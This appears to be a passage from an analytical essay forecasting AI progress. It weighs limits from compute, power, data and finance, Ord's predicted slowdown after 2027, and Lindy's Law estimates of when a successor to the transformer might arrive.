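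Judging by Epoch's own figures, the trend probably can't last much longer than that. Epoch expects the world's installed AI computing capacity to grow only 2.3-fold a year, and in 2025 one frontier run occupied about 2.5% of it. If runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, that share nearly doubles every year and reaches 20% in late 2028. For comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Their share may rise, since Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But once a single run takes up a large part of the total, runs can grow only about as fast as the total, so a tenfold increase would take 2.8 years instead of 1.5.

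Chip production shows no sign of stopping before then. The research firm DIGITIMES expects shipments of AI accelerators to rise from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

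The largest single data centre may not grow for a while. In a table from June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July and no site to overtake it until October 2027. It expected the largest site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Labs can split a training run between sites, so the wait need not slow them down.

Electricity could become a tighter limit than chips by 2030, according to the consultancy Gartner (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*). Collins (2026), in *AI servers set to out-consume every traditional data center by 2027*, gives the same year for power consumption to exceed capacity. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. OpenAI has committed to building 12 gigawatts of computing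 infrastructure by then, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. One of those runs would need at least a third of that capacity, and possibly more than all of it.

It is harder to predict when a shortage of text would limit scaling, because labs can partly replace text with other data. Epoch reports that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year and that high-quality human text is becoming scarce. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it could run out within this decade. They also describe substitutes, such as simulations, data from agents' own attempts, and answers that a model improves by reasoning for longer and then learns from. If these fell short, the effect on loss would differ from that of a chip shortage. In the scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, the data term stops falling when the dataset stops growing.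 More compute then lowers loss by less than the compute-only law predicted, so returns flatten by the strict definition even though the cause is a shortage of data.

### Whether the money will last

Among the limits on scaling, the outlook for finance has worsened most recently. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus* reports that in November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of global spending on AI accelerators by 28% for 2028, 41% for 2029 and 40% for 2030. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cuts to slower growth in new revenue at frontier labs, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres.

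Even after these cuts to its forecast, SemiAnalysis expects spending in 2030 to be more than double the 2026 level. It cut its forecast for the total area of silicon in AI accelerators from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%, so the supply of compute should fall short of earlier expectations by a smaller percentage than spending.

Even so, the growth it predicts is slow by recent standards. If spending slightly more than doubles in four years, it grows about 20% a year, whereas Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At the slower rate, and with their estimates for hardware and algorithms, effective compute would grow about 5.4-fold a year instead of 11-fold, so progress would slow but be far from stopping.

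The labs' revenue explains some of the caution. Anthropic's grew by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 140% in an earlier quarter that year, according to Bloomberg Opinion. That is still extremely fast, but Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. The cloud companies' finances are also stretched. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

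Forecasters disagree about when AI spending will slow. Goldman Sachs thinks AI capital spending could peak as early as the first half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈*. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81% in 2027. It also warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030 because revenue won't justify it all, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*. Both Gartner forecasts could be right if companies build first and discover the losses later. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, considers plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled but says companies still have time to renegotiate projects for 2029 and beyond.

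### Ord's forecast and deliberate limits

Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from February 2026. He thought labs could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and then perhaps tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford a training run that large. After that, each step would be very expensive.

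His forecast is mainly about cost, so it belongs with the slowdowns in inputs. He said nobody knows whether new ideas will revive the existing methods or give labs something else to scale. He expected scaling to continue but become perhaps half as important as before. He also argued that benchmarks might hide the slowdown, partly because labs train hardest on the abilities that benchmarks measure.

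The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss weakens his wider case, but the prediction itself is still open, because it concerns 2027 and later.

The timing of a deliberate slowdown is the hardest to predict. Genewein and colleagues think accidents, misuse or a public backlash might lead to one, but that competition between countries could prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed how to measure capabilities in order to set limits on development. Governments already restrict some inputs, and DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 chips partly because of new American export controls.

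A limit on the size of training runs would give labs more time to find a successor to transformers, because they would reach any flattening of returns later and could still run small experiments. A limit on capabilities would also apply to the successor.

On this evidence, inputs will probably keep growing quickly through 2027 and slow between 2028 and 2030. Returns could flatten earlier or much later.

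### Alexander's estimate of the second date

Astral Codex Ten estimates the date of the next paradigm with Lindy's Law, the same as-long-again rule that it recommends for trends. Suppose the last shift was T years ago and R years remain until the next. If today is a random moment between the two, the share of the interval that has passed, T/(T + R), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next shift comes within t years when that share is at least T/(T + t), which has probability

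P = t/(t + T)

The result depends heavily on which earlier discovery counts as the last shift.

| Last shift | T | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 20% | 33% |

Alexander uses the second and third rows to answer people who think human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within about five. The odds in the first row are much higher, but they are for an advance as big as reasoning models, which were an evolution under the definition used here. They are therefore the odds of another useful addition to the transformer.

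The rule uses no information about AI except one date. One check is to assume instead that landmarks arrive at a constant average rate. Alexander's list has one as large as the transformer in the 16 years since 2010, which implies a 22% chance of another within four years. Counting chatbots and reasoning models as well brings the total to three and the chance to 53%. The rule gives somewhat higher figures, 31% and 67%, but what is counted still affects the estimate more than which formula is used.

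The list is a weak basis for either calculation. Alexander compiled it with hindsight, and it includes two small recent steps but leaves out the LSTM. Lists like this make progress seem to speed up, because people remember recent steps better than old ones of the same size.

It's also unclear whether the search is getting easier. Alexander thinks more researchers, and eventually AI systems, will make the next shift come sooner than the rule predicts. Genewein and colleagues mention an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They expect automated research to outweigh any similar growth in the effort AI research needs, at least at first, because a lab could run 18 times as many artificial researchers far sooner than it could train that many people. The artificial researchers would help less if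 their ideas remained as poor as Tworek says they are now.

The next shift may already have happened. Someone applying the rule in 2018 could easily have overlooked the transformer and counted from deep learning. A design published in 2024 could turn out to be the transformer's successor, in which case labs would only need to recognise it and scale it up.

### Combining the dates

If the current curve levels off in four years, at the end of 2030, and a lab needs one year to scale up a discovery, the discovery has to come within three years. With T = 9, the chance of that is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. It would be 60% with T = 2 and 16% with T = 16. The result depends as much on when the curve levels off. With T = 9, the chance is 10% if that happens in two years and 44% if it happens in eight.

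The calculation can also treat the first date as unknown. If the rule applies to scaling as well, and the scaling era began in 2019, the chance that scaling still pays after t years is 7/(7 + t). The chance that a successor is ready first is then

∫ 9/(9 + t)² · 7/(8 + t) dt ≈ 42%

where t runs from zero to infinity. The first factor is the probability density for a discovery after t years, and the second is the chance that scaling still pays a year later. With T = 2 the answer is 63%, and with T = 16 it is 34%.

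These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They show that a successor arriving in time is neither very unlikely nor something to count on. They also show that people who define "paradigm" differently can disagree about the odds even if they agree about how AI will develop. The numbers leave out the possibility that labs keep extending the transformer, which could delay the flattening without a new paradigm.

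### What experts expect

Surveys of researchers are less useful here than they seem. In a survey included in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe a relatively broad consensus in 2026 that today's pretraining, fine-tuning and longer reasoning are not enough for human-level AI.

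Neither statement is about returns to scaling, which could continue for years without producing AGI. "Current AI approaches" is also vague. A respondent in 2025 might have counted continual learning as a new approach, whereas Genewein and colleagues count it as an evolution. Their consensus is therefore compatible with transformers remaining the basis of AI for many years.

The forecasting questions on Metaculus and Manifold don't settle which will come first either, because they cover only whether the transformer will stay ahead of other designs.

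### If labs search only when scaling stops

The combined calculation assumes the two dates are independent, which they probably aren't. Alexander expects labs to search hard only once scaling stops, and Genewein and colleagues also expect shifts mainly after a ceiling. If they are right, a successor is less likely to be ready beforehand than calculated. But if Alexander is right, it is also much more likely to arrive soon afterwards, and the important question is how long the gap lasts.

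Alexander's answer of "a few months" requires a much higher rate of success. With T = 9, Lindy's Law gives a 2.7% chance of a discovery in the next three months. The search would have to become about 25 times as productive for labs to have an even chance of recovering in that time. Alexander could reply that labs don't need a discovery because they already have proposals to test. But the largest pretraining runs take about three months, so his timetable leaves room for about one full-scale attempt. If the first proposal failed, the pause would be longer.

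A shortage of money would hold back the search for a new paradigm as well as scaling, and start-ups without revenue would probably suffer first. A long wait for a new paradigm is therefore more likely after a financial slowdown than after a technical one, unless the shortage pushed labs towards methods that need less compute.

Labs began work on both the transformer and reasoning models before the older methods had stalled, which suggests that they don't wait for returns to flatten before trying something new. But that early work was cheap compared with a frontier training run today.

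### Whether progress would resume on the same trend

Alexander goes further and argues that a new paradigm would probably start at the level language models had reached and improve at the same rate. If so, a forecaster could extend the current trend without knowing what the new paradigm will be. Genewein and colleagues think the effects of a true paradigm shift are as hard to predict as the shift itself, which would make the current trend nearly useless for forecasting progress after one.

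The best evidence for Alexander's view is that training compute kept growing at the same pace when transformers replaced recurrent networks and when reasoning models arrived. The labs' data centres would also remain after a stall, and if construction continued, a successor would have more compute available than the last transformer did. OpenAI's pretraining recovered quickly after levelling off, though that didn't require a new paradigm.

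Compute may keep growing on trend while its effect on capabilities changes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so anyone who extended the LSTM's trend in 2017 would have predicted too little progress.

Gaps between paradigms can also be longer. Alexander's own list has no entries between 1967 and 2010, when neural networks lacked suitable hardware, and in aviation new paradigms stopped replacing old ones.

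The trend's usefulness for forecasting therefore depends on the kind of successor. If the successor runs on the same chips and learns from the same text, as hybrids and diffusion models do, a reasonable central guess is that the trend will continue. A method that needed a hundredth of the data might quickly rise above the trend, and one that needed analog chips could stay below it for years.
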